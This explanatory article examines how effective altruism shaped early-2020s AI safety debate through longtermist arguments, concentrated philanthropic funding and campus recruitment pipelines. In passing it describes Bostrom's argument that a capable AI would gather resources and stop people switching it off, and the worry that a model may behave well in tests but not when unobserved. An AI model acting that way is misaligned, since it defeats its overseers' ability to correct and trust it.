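# Effective altruism's dominance in the AI safety debate of the early 2020s, and the backlash against it

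## What effective altruism is and how it came to care about AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a social and philosophical movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and then try to do it. It took its name in Oxford in 2011, and its members began by asking which charities save the most lives for a given sum and how much a well-off person ought to give. Over the next decade, many of its leading members came to believe that preventing a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) was among the most valuable things anyone could do. By the early 2020s, the movement supplied much of the money and vocabulary, and many of the recruits, for the debate about that danger. AI ethics scholars, investors, technology enthusiasts and some of its own members began attacking the movement in late 2022, and by 2026 the Trump administration was attacking it too.

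### The basic terms

In *Defining effective altruism*, William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the movement's founders, proposes a definition with an intellectual part and a practical part. The intellectual part is using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do as much good as possible with given resources, and the practical part is acting on the answer. "Good" means, at least tentatively, the welfare of everyone, counted impartially. The definition names no cause, so malaria, factory farming and AI all have to be judged by the same standard. Members think the comparison is worth making because they believe some options do enormously more good than others. According to the movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, some charities reach 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources.

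*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) roughly defines longtermism as the view that making the distant future go better is one of the main moral tasks facing people today. The distant future here means thousands or millions of years from now. Strong longtermism is the further view that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future. Many effective altruists accept neither view.

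An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A permanent dictatorship would qualify even if nobody died. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that on many theories of value, even a small reduction in such risk is enormously valuable. In an earlier paper, quoted in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, he wrote that for a certain kind of utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four."

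The rationalist community is a separate movement that overlaps heavily with EA, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area. It formed around two blogs, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten), whose readers wanted to reason better, using probabilities where possible. Many of them worried about AI before effective altruism existed.

Two research fields study the harms of AI, and much of the later dispute was between them. AI safety here means research on severe or catastrophic harm from advanced systems. A typical question is whether a model that behaves well in tests will still do so when nobody can check it. AI ethics concerns present harms in areas such as bias, labour, surveillance and accountability. A typical question is whether a hiring program turns down qualified women. Safety researchers tend to come from computer science, mathematics and analytic philosophy, while ethics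 researchers draw more on law and the social sciences. Some writers use "AI safety" for both fields, which causes much confusion.

### From malaria nets to AI

In 1972 the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so a child dying on another continent has the same claim on our help as a child drowning in a nearby pond. This suggests that donors in rich countries should give abroad, where their money goes furthest. The standard example is paying for insecticide-treated bednets. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) puts the cost of saving a life with nets at about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, and takes that as roughly the best that money can reliably do in the near future.

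The next premise extends Singer's point from distance in space to distance in time. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) asks the reader to choose between sparing one person from torture ten years from now and sparing two people a hundred years from now. Anyone who chooses to spare the two accepts that the date of a harm does not matter in itself. Economists discount future money largely because people expect to be richer later, a reason that does not apply to pain.

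The argument also depends on how many people could live in the future. Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving for the billion years that the Earth should stay habitable, with ten billion people living in each century. The expected number of future people is then 100 trillion, more than 10,000 times the number alive today. Greaves and MacAskill reach the same figure by assuming that humanity lasts about a million years, a plausible span for a mammal species. They consider 100 trillion very cautious because it leaves out space settlement and the possibility of conscious software, and their main estimate is a trillion trillion.

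The vast size of the future is a reason to act only if people can affect it, and the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict. Longtermists reply that some states of the world last once they are reached. Greaves and colleagues compare history to a golf ball blown around a green until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is one such lasting state. A world controlled by a superintelligent AI may be another, because software can be copied indefinitely and does not age, so the goals of the first system to gain power (or of the dictator who owned it) might persist for as long as civilisation did. AI could therefore matter even to people who see nothing bad in future generations never existing. For them, extinction loses most of its extra importance, but they may still care whether the generations that do exist live well or badly, which AI could also determine.

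The other two premises are neglectedness and tractability, which together with scale make up the checklist that effective altruists apply to any cause. Neglectedness matters because the first people to work on a problem usually find the easiest gains. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill could point to only one major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, which spent under $30 million a year on it, and to small safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. They say they are unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold in a world that already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term work. Tractability is how much of the problem extra money would solve, and they concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence on this.

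### A worked example

They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century. They also assume that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would remove a hundredth of that risk, a reduction of one in 100,000. A donation of $100 is a ten-millionth of that sum, so it reduces the risk by one in a trillion. By their calculation, with 100 trillion people to come, $100 does as much good as saving 100 lives, compared with 0.025 if spent on nets.

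The table repeats the calculation for different numbers of people. The right-hand column replaces the cautious 0.1% with 5%, the median answer in a survey of 352 AI researchers that Greaves and MacAskill cite.

| People who count | Lives per $100 if the risk is 0.1% | Lives per $100 if the risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (those now alive) | 0.008 | 0.4 |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 5 |
| 100 trillion | 100 | 5,000 |
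| 1 million trillion | 1 million | 50 million |
| 1 trillion trillion | 1 trillion | 50 trillion |
| *Bednets, for comparison* | *0.025* | *0.025* |

At the cautious level of risk, the result depends on how many future people are counted. If only people now alive count, nets come out ahead by a factor of three, but with a future population of 100 trillion, AI comes out ahead by a factor of 4,000. That margin is wide enough for AI to stay ahead even if the other guesses are badly wrong. If $1 billion averted only one catastrophe in 10,000 instead of one in 100, AI would still be ahead by a factor of 40.

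But if the guess about tractability is right, anyone who thinks the risk is above about 0.3% can ignore future people and still prefer AI work to nets. At 5%, AI work is 16 times as good as nets even when counting only people alive today. This is why many people who worry about AI have no particular interest in longtermism; they think the technology may kill them and their children. Their version of the argument doesn't need astronomical numbers, but it depends much more on the claim that $1 billion averts 1% of catastrophes, because with only eight billion lives at stake there is little margin for error.

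The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that longtermists have inflated estimates of this kind. The row for 100 billion people shows how much can depend on one assumption. If humanity faces a steady 10% risk of extinction in every century, it can expect to last about ten centuries, and surviving this one secures about 100 billion lives, a thousandth of the supposedly cautious figure. AI then beats nets by four to one at the low level of risk, and a modest mistake elsewhere would eliminate that lead. To get the huge numbers, a longtermist has to believe both that the danger is serious now and that it will later fall to almost nothing and stay there. Some do believe this, because they think a civilisation with safe superintelligence or settlements on many planets would be very hard to destroy, but this is a further, speculative premise.

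Counting only people alive today also changes how AI compares with other disasters. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* calculates that reducing the risk of nuclear war would cost $1,250 per life saved, assuming a 40% chance of such a war in the next hundred years, five billion deaths if it happens, and a cost of $25 billion to cut the risk by a hundredth. On the 0.1% estimate, AI work costs $12,500 per living person saved. Longtermists rank most nuclear wars well below extinction because there would be survivors, but someone who counts only living people has much less reason to do so.

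A large future population increases the potential harm as much as the potential benefit. If the $1 billion added more risk by speeding up dangerous systems than it removed by making them safer, the same arithmetic would give an equally vast loss. Estimates of future population can't show whether the money would increase or reduce the risk.

### How the idea and the movement met

Fear of uncontrollable machines is older than effective altruism. Alan Turing raised the prospect in 1951. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how a machine cleverer than any human could design a still cleverer one, and so on, in what he called an intelligence explosion.

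In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to bring about superhuman AI sooner. He soon decided that such a system would be dangerous unless somebody worked out how to give it the right goals, and the institute turned to that problem. In 2009 he started LessWrong. That same year, in Oxford, MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). The two circles had different concerns and, at first, mostly different members. They met in Oxford, among other places, because Bostrom ran his Future of Humanity Institute at the same university.

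In 2011 Giving What We Can and a new careers charity, 80,000 Hours, voted on a name for their joint parent organisation. They chose "Centre for Effective Altruism", which gave the movement its name. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set out an older worry systematically, arguing that almost any goal, even making paperclips, would give a sufficiently capable system reasons to gather resources and to prevent people from switching it off. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten, higher than for any other source. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* brought longtermism to general readers in August 2022, three months before the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors.

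### Who the members are

The movement is small. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in EA, used its *EA Survey 2019* to estimate that there were about 6,500 active members, with a plausible range of 4,700 to 10,000, and classed about 2,300 of them as highly engaged. More recently, *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 10,000 people took an active part in the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes in 2025, up from 8,000 the year before. That count includes people who attended a single regional conference and leaves out members who had no dealings with the centre.

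The best source on the movement's make-up is the latest EA Survey, from 2024, which had 2,078 respondents. Of these, 68.8% were men and 26.3% were women, and three quarters were white. Their average age was 32.4, and nearly 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. About 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 4.5% placed themselves on the right, and 7.3% called themselves libertarians. Nobody knows how well the sample represents the whole movement, but it probably overrepresents the most committed members.

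Respondents rated each cause separately, and 35% made AI risk a top priority, compared with 30% for global health and poverty. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that around 70% rated each of these causes a top or near-top priority. In 2015 global health was rated well above every other cause, but the rating for AI has risen ever since. Commitment to the movement predicts these views far better than age or sex does, with the most engaged members ranking AI higher and global health lower. When respondents divided up the movement's resources, however, they gave longtermist causes only 35% on average, slightly less than they gave to helping people alive today. They also disagreed about whether the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good. Critics who treat EA, longtermism and fear of AI as one creed are describing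 a minority of members, although highly committed members are overrepresented in that minority.

People don't need effective altruism to worry about AI. Greaves and MacAskill list the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates among those who had voiced concern. By September 2026, according to a *Politico* poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Effective altruists, who number about ten thousand, could make up only a negligible part of that group.

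### What "dominance" could mean

A group this small can still dominate a debate, but "dominance" can mean several things, each of which needs different evidence. One is the share of AI safety spending that came from donors in the movement. Researchers can measure that share using grant records, but the result depends heavily on whether they count only philanthropy or also spending by companies and governments.

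Effective altruism's dominance can refer to its share of the people working on AI safety. A few thousand committed members would be a small fraction of the citizens worried about AI, but they could fill most of the posts in a research field with only a few hundred workers. The evidence for this kind of dominance comes from surveys and career histories, though someone may take an EA grant or attend an EA conference without sharing the movement's beliefs.

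Dominance can also mean setting the terms in which everyone argues, including opponents. If a senator asks a witness for the probability of human extinction, or a newspaper divides experts by whether they fear superintelligence, the framing has spread well beyond the people who promoted it. This kind of dominance is the hardest to measure. Some of the vocabulary came from the rationalists rather than effective altruists, and I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion decades before effective altruism existed.

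## How a few donors paid for the field

Financial dominance is the easiest kind to measure, because the largest donors publish most of their grants. In the early 2020s, most of the philanthropic money for AI safety came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, and from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. FTX joined them for a few months in 2022.

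### From donor to grantee

Moskovitz and Tuna let other people choose most of the projects they fund. They give through a foundation, Good Ventures, which takes advice from a separate organisation, Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since November 2025). Open Philanthropy's grantmakers look for promising projects, investigate them and recommend a sum, and Good Ventures pays. Recipients include research groups, university laboratories and individuals. In April 2023, for example, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, received $4.0 million as "general support", which it can spend as it sees fit.

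Most grants were much smaller than that. The fullest outside account, Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023, updated January 2025), puts Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant at about $257,000 and its mean at $1.67 million. A gap that wide means a few very large grants, such as $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, made up much of the total.

Tallinn gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recruits outside "recommenders" to estimate how much good additional money would do at each organisation that applies. The fund combines their estimates with the funder's own to arrive at a sum for each applicant. Twelve recommenders took part in 2025, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). They worked in three tracks, including one for fairness and one for freedom. By McAleese's count, the fund's median AI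 safety grant was $100,000 and its mean was $274,000.

The Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, makes the smallest grants. Its median grant of $25,000 might pay for one person to retrain or do some months of independent research. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the fund's money in 2022, and individual donors about half. Moskovitz's money can therefore pass through Good Ventures and then the Long-Term Future Fund before it reaches a researcher, and adding up the funds' totals counts it twice. McAleese subtracted Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund to avoid this. Tallinn was the largest funder of both his own fund and a newer one, Lightspeed Grants, so a list of funds can make the donors look more varied than they are.

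The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and closed that November, when FTX went bankrupt. McAleese estimates that it gave about $32 million to AI safety by August and accepted only about 4% of applications. Grants ranged from $30,000 for prizes at a computer vision conference to $5 million for Ought, a non-profit building an AI research assistant. McAleese left out grants made after 1 August because the bankruptcy process could force recipients to return them, and he warns that recipients may never have received some of the earlier grants in full.

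### Who paid in 2023

The field had started very small. McAleese cites estimates of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017 and about $40 million from effective altruists in 2019. He puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending since 2017 at about $336 million, or 12% of the $2.8 billion it had given to all causes. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, an academic book chapter by Campos and Schiff, gives almost the same figure, $330 million by 2023.

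The next table shows shares for 2023, calculated from McAleese's numbers. The narrow definition covers only the three grantmaking funds still active that year. The broad one adds his estimates for companies' safety teams and for academic research.

| Source of money, 2023 | Amount | Share, narrow definition | Share, broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46 million | 57% | 37% |
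| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million | 37% | 24% |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.3 million | 5% | 3% |
| AI companies | $32 million | not counted | 26% |
| Academia | $11 million | not counted | 9% |
| *Total* | | *$80.3 million* | *$123.3 million* |

The funds of Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn supplied about 95% of the money on the narrow definition and 62% on the broad one.

The estimates in the bottom two rows are much rougher than the others. For companies, McAleese guessed the size of the safety teams at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a small firm called Conjecture, and multiplied by about twice the typical salary to cover overheads and computing. His range runs from $19 million to $54 million, and he thinks the central figure is probably too low. For academia, his upper bound is $64 million. If both upper bounds are right, the three funds' share falls to about 40%. But some of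 the academic money came from the same donors, which would raise their share. The US National Science Foundation had announced $20 million for safety research over two years, half of it in 2023, and Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of the $20 million.

Counting government money changes the result even more. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million, then about $125 million, for a taskforce on advanced AI models. Adding that to the 2023 total would cut the three funds' share to about a third. McAleese also left off his chart a 2021 cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The gift was worth $665 million, nearly twice everything Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety. The claim that a few donors dominated is therefore strong for research grants, where these donors' funding determined what most independent groups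 could do, but much weaker for all the money set aside for AI risk.

McAleese also left out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and the effects of AI on jobs, because he was counting only research on the risks of advanced AI, including existential risk. His figures therefore don't measure what share of spending on all the harms of AI came from effective altruists.

### The money since 2024

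More recent commitments are much larger. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, reports that the organisation committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, more than McAleese had counted for its whole history. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation under the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Some of the money will take years to spend. A $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three years.

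*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an outside count compiled from the public grants database in October 2024, put Open Philanthropy's grants for that year at $28 million, a sixth of the official $168 million. Most of the gap comes from what each figure covers. The outside analyst used a single category of grants and removed those on policy, leaving only technical safety. A reader commented that Open Philanthropy paid for much of the field's training and recruitment from a separate budget for work on global catastrophic risks. The official figure covers technical research, security and field-building, which means spending to increase the number of people working on a problem. Technical research alone came to $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

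An $18 million gap remains between the outside count and the official figure for technical work. The analyst stopped counting before the end of the year, and the public database is incomplete. Alexander Berger, the organisation's chief executive, explains in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that the database generally leaves out money the organisation directs for donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15% of what the organisation raised or directed in 2024, across all causes, and more than $200 million in 2025. Outsiders who rely on the database will miss more money as these donations grow.

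Tallinn's fund has not grown nearly this fast. It expected to distribute $34.92 million from its 2025 round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the share for AI at about $29 million. In 2023 Open Philanthropy spent about one and a half times as much on AI safety as Tallinn's fund did. By 2025 Open Philanthropy's technical grants alone were more than five times the fund's total giving to AI.

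Other donors have arrived, and nobody has a reliable figure for the total. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to climate work in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. That would put AI safety philanthropy at $450 million to $750 million, and the organisation's own $168 million at 22% to 37% of it. This is well below its 57% share in the narrow column for 2023, although the two totals probably don't cover the same kinds of work.

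### What concentration does to a field

A group that gets most of its income from one donor is vulnerable when that donor's priorities change. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from a few small areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and declined to enter new ones, including research on whether AI systems could have moral status. It reopened that subject to funding in late 2025. Open Philanthropy apologised to the grantees who lost money, and said that so much reliance on one funder was a structural risk. Campos and Schiff cite FTX, an earlier and harsher example, when they argue that a movement that depends on a few wealthy donors takes on those donors' risks, and that a wider base of support would make it more resilient.

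For policy groups, who gives the money matters as well as how much they give. Coefficient Giving explains that a conservative group is more persuasive with visibly conservative backers, and a group lobbying in Europe with European ones. Some conservative groups may not suit Good Ventures at all. Many of its best grantees also want only a minority of their income from any one source. Suppose such a group could usefully spend $2 million a year but will take at most half its income from Good Ventures. It has to raise the other $1 million elsewhere. If it raises only $300,000, it can accept no more than $300,000 from Good Ventures, even if Good Ventures would give more. Each dollar from a new donor therefore brings in roughly one more, but the group remains short of money until it finds such a donor.

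The evidence that people hesitate to criticise their funders is mostly testimony. When two researchers wrote a critique of the study of existential risk in 2021, some senior scholars warned them privately that criticising central figures could lose them grants from effective altruist sources, including Open Philanthropy. The two said that some of these scholars had tried to stop them from publishing, and that they didn't know whether the fear was justified. William MacAskill responded by offering to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Open Philanthropy's staff have since said that they have funded hundreds of people who disagree with them about basic premises, including some who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk. Both accounts could be true, since people with nowhere else to apply may fear even a tolerant funder. Any papers they decided not to write would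 not appear in grant records.

Mistakes are also harder to catch in this field than in most. Campos and Schiff compare it with environmental philanthropy, where a donor can check carbon emissions or water quality. Nobody can count the catastrophes a grant prevented, so grantmakers rely on their beliefs about how AI will develop and which interventions will help. If one funder pays for most of the work, its beliefs determine much of what the field studies.

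A single funding decision shifted the technical research of a large part of the field toward evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found that 68% of Open Philanthropy's technical safety money in 2024 went to this work. Spending on everything else fell from $62 million in 2022 to a projected $11 million in 2024. The analyst worried that the field would learn in detail how dangerous new systems were without getting any better at controlling them. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker agreed with most of the analysis and explained that many of the grants came from a single call for proposals. There were good reasons for the call, and Berger reports that governments and AI companies were soon using some of the resulting tests to check whether models could help with cyberattacks or the creation of pandemics.

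The funder has been fairly open about its errors. Berger wrote that its rate of spending on technical safety in 2024 had been "too slow" and that it should have expanded earlier. He blamed difficulty hiring senior staff and disappointment with past grants, and said the organisation had adjusted too slowly as better AI models made the research more productive. Peter Favaloro, who took over its technical safety grants in late 2024, also said that a shortage of grantmakers had slowed the work, although he had been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. One organisation's hiring trouble would have mattered much less in a field with several funders of similar size. By October 2025 Coefficient Giving had acknowledged that it and Good Ventures held "a concentrated share" of the philanthropic money, and had invited other donors to correct its blind spots.

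Many of the field's donors and grantmakers know the people who run the leading AI companies. Campos and Schiff also argue that these ties may make funders unwilling to pay for work that the companies would see as hostile, though their chapter documents no grant refused for that reason.

The 2026 budget is much larger, so more now depends on a few people's judgement. According to Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Its leaders think powerful AI may arrive within a few years, which would make delay harmful, and they still expect to turn down many good proposals. But fast approval leaves less time to notice a mistake, and the grants are now much bigger.

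### Would anyone else have paid?

The main defence of these donors is that for years hardly anyone else was interested. Open Philanthropy says very few philanthropists took the risk seriously when it began funding the subject in 2015. Greaves and MacAskill's count of a single major foundation in 2021 supports this.

Coefficient Giving cites its 2019 grant of $250,000 to a summer programme, which some students connected with Stanford were running as a side project, as an example of what early money could do. The programme grew into ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. It began that model with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Some of them would surely have entered the field anyway,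 so the figure overstates what the grant achieved. But few conventional foundations would have backed a student project on a subject that most experts then considered remote.

How far this excuses the concentration of funding depends on what would have happened without it. Until about 2020 the field would probably have been much smaller, since other donors were free to enter and stayed away. The defence is weaker for later years, when governments and companies had started paying for safety research. It is also a defence only against the charge that these donors crowded others out. A grantee who is afraid to criticise a funder has the same problem even if the funder never had any rivals.

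The funder has tried to create some competition. It advises more than 20 individual donors and tells new ones that it can usually find them grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. The funder is looking for partners, so it has an interest in giving a high estimate, but its reasoning is sound: a new donor can support groups that Good Ventures can't or won't.

AI ethics had different donors, mostly large American foundations with long records in civil rights and social policy. Google pushed out the computer scientist Timnit Gebru after a dispute over a paper on language models, and in 2021 she launched the Distributed AI Research Institute with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and others. The Center for AI Safety received more than that in a single grant in April 2023. But in November 2023, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur,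 announced more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest. That was two and a half times what the three safety funds gave that year, though the foundations may take several years to pay out the money they pledged.

The balance of funding has since shifted heavily towards safety. In October 2025 another group of ten foundations, with many of the same members, promised $500 million over five years for work on AI and democracy, labour, education and culture. That is an average of $100 million a year, compared with $351 million from Coefficient Giving for AI safety in 2025 and more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Foundation grants understate the resources of AI ethics, which also draws on university departments and companies' "responsible AI" teams. These grants matter most to groups outside both, such as Gebru's, that want to criticise the industry without taking its money.

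## Recruitment through campuses and career advice

The donors who paid for AI safety research also paid to find new researchers. Coefficient Giving has a team of 11 for this, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025, mostly for work on AI. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one of the team's grantmakers argues that someone who spends a career on AI safety can nearly double their effect by persuading an equally talented friend to do the same, and that the persuading may take only a little time. The argument depends on careers being easy to influence, and the grantmaker thinks the evidence shows that they are. Critics of the movement mostly agree, and they worry about how easily careers can be influenced.

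### One student's path

The grantmaker gives the example of Adam, a Harvard student. He had long thought that superintelligent AI would be frightening, but he didn't expect it in his lifetime. At college he joined the Harvard AI safety club's reading group, which used a standard course called AI Safety Fundamentals. He made most of his close friends there, and he grew more worried as language models improved. At a club retreat he met Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley. He then applied to MATS, the training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, and spent his fellowship at Redwood. He took time off from his degree to stay on, and still works there.

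Many recruits also take advice from 80,000 Hours, named for the length of a typical career. It publishes guides and a podcast, runs a job board and advises people one to one. Catherine, another of the grantmaker's examples, found 80,000 Hours online before university. At Oxford she joined the effective altruism group, where friends argued with her about AI until she became interested. She then went on to two research fellowships.

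| Step | What the recruit gets | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Student group | Books, food, events | Open Philanthropy; since 2025, the Centre for Effective Altruism for EA groups |
| Reading course | Readings and weekly discussion | The student group, or BlueDot Impact, a Coefficient Giving grantee, for online courses |
| Retreat or workshop | Food, lodging, sometimes travel | The student group or the host, often with the same donor's money |
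| Career advice | Guides and calls, free of charge | 80,000 Hours, a Coefficient Giving grantee |
| MATS | A stipend, housing, meals, travel, computing | MATS, a Coefficient Giving grantee |
| Job | A salary | An AI company, a government or a non-profit, which may have the same donor |

For its autumn 2026 fellowship, MATS offered $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing. A student could therefore go from a free book to a first research job with one donor helping to pay at every step. Few people follow the whole route, though. Only about a fifth of the fellows in four recent MATS cohorts were undergraduates, and more applicants came through personal recommendations, posts on X, online courses, LessWrong or 80,000 Hours than through student groups.

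### The Stanford case

Nitasha Tiku described this system in *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse*, which the Washington Post published in July 2023 and the Anchorage Daily News reprinted. Her main subject was Gabriel Mukobi, a Stanford undergraduate who cared about ending animal farming and at first found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. He joined the university's effective altruism club, and by 2022 rapid progress in AI had made the warnings more plausible to him. That summer he announced a new group, Stanford AI Alignment, with a diagram of a tree. The soil represented a broad intake of students, and the roots represented the most promising of them, whom the group would funnel up the trunk. He wrote that the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" because some people considered the field disreputable.

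Mukobi then emailed students about a seminar that counted towards their degrees, offering free bubble tea at the introduction. He mentioned human extinction but not effective altruism or longtermism. By the time of the report, 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses.

Open Philanthropy gave more than $1.5 million to two Stanford academics, Steve Luby and Paul Edwards, to launch an initiative on existential risk. The initiative supported student research, held an annual conference and sponsored a student group. Luby found the arguments about AI risk persuasive, and said nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be concerned. Edwards still thought climate change was the bigger threat, and he disliked how much of the field's discussion took place on its own forums, without academic experts.

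Tiku also reported that Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into a "pipeline of talent", and that a student leader could earn as much as $80,000 a year through a fellowship. The fellowship also offered $14,500 towards health insurance and a group budget of up to $100,000. An Open Philanthropy employee replied online that the half a billion dollars was roughly the organisation's total spending on AI over eight years, including its grants for effective altruism and existential risk in general. The employee said that less than 5% of it, under $25 million, went to student groups and courses, and that the $80,000 was for someone who took a year out to organise full-time in an expensive city. The employee also gave one group's costs as an example of a typical budget: about $3,000 for a retreat, $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books and $200 for software.

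The reply shows that the campus operation was much smaller than a reader of the article would think. It doesn't dispute that one donor was supporting AI safety clubs at universities across the United States and Europe, or that the donor paid students for work that other student clubs leave to volunteers.

Most paid organisers were part-time. The rate for American undergraduates in late 2024 was generally $21 to $27 an hour, so ten hours a week over a 30-week academic year would have paid $6,300 to $8,100. Open Philanthropy's *Announcing Open Phil’s University Group Organizer* also described the Century Fellowship, which offered over $100,000 a year for two years and was partly for exceptional full-time organisers.

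Open Philanthropy (2024) stopped accepting new applications to pay undergraduate organisers at the end of that year. Organisers it surveyed said the money made them more motivated and led them to work longer hours, but that other students often disapproved of it. It decided that organisers who had to explain unusual ideas shouldn't also have to defend their wages. It continued to pay graduate students and full-time staff, and to cover AI safety groups' expenses.

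Some effective altruists objected. One pointed out that students who need to earn money would find it harder to organise, and so to build a career in the movement. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, argued that a club devoted to cost-effectiveness would now have to explain why its funder had dropped a cost-effective grant for the sake of appearances.

### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

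80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but for years it also researched careers in other fields. In April 2025 it announced that it would focus on helping the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of intellectual work. According to its *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, and there was little time to influence it before laws and norms were in place. 80,000 Hours said it would do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. It kept its old articles online and still lists jobs in other fields, but has raised the bar for them.

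The original announcement referred to AGI by 2030. 80,000 Hours changed this to "within the next decade" in early 2026, because it now considers 2030 to 2035 more likely than any earlier date. The change matters for students choosing a degree, who might have little time to contribute if AGI came in 2029.

Someone who wants career advice on malaria work now has to look elsewhere. Coefficient Giving funds one alternative, Probably Good, which advises students and people early in their careers.

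Within the movement, *The soul of EA is in trouble* argued that 80,000 Hours was declaring the search for the best cause finished, when that search was the core of effective altruism. Koehler defended the decision, replying that any organisation trying to do good has to choose an intermediate goal. That is true, but students had gone to 80,000 Hours partly for help choosing between such goals.

### How many people it produced

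Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 1,100 full-time AI safety workers, up from about 400 in 2022. The number of technical researchers doubled to 600, while the number in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work rose from 100 to 500.

Both totals are rough. McAleese found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. A reader who works on safety in academia objected that this leaves out many researchers whose employers don't describe themselves as AI safety organisations. The list also counts Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one place and 40 in another, but the undercount is probably larger than the overcount.

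A good part of this workforce doesn't depend on effective altruist donors. McAleese's figures put about 135 of the 1,100 workers at the British AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and their American counterpart. He also included the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which are better known for work on AI's present harms.

The best evidence on how many people came through the movement is a 2023 Open Philanthropy survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including staff at AI companies. Respondents listed, without prompting, the four biggest influences on their careers. A university group was named by 25%, 80,000 Hours by 20%, effective altruism conferences by 12% and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing by 11%. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Open Philanthropy's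 team was funding.

That would make effective altruist institutions a major route into the field, though far from the only one. However, the funder chose whom to ask and wanted to evaluate its own grants, so the sample probably leans towards people it already knew. The survey also covered catastrophic risks other than AI. It measured influence rather than belief, so a researcher who joined an effective altruism club at 19 and now rejects the movement would still count towards the 25%.

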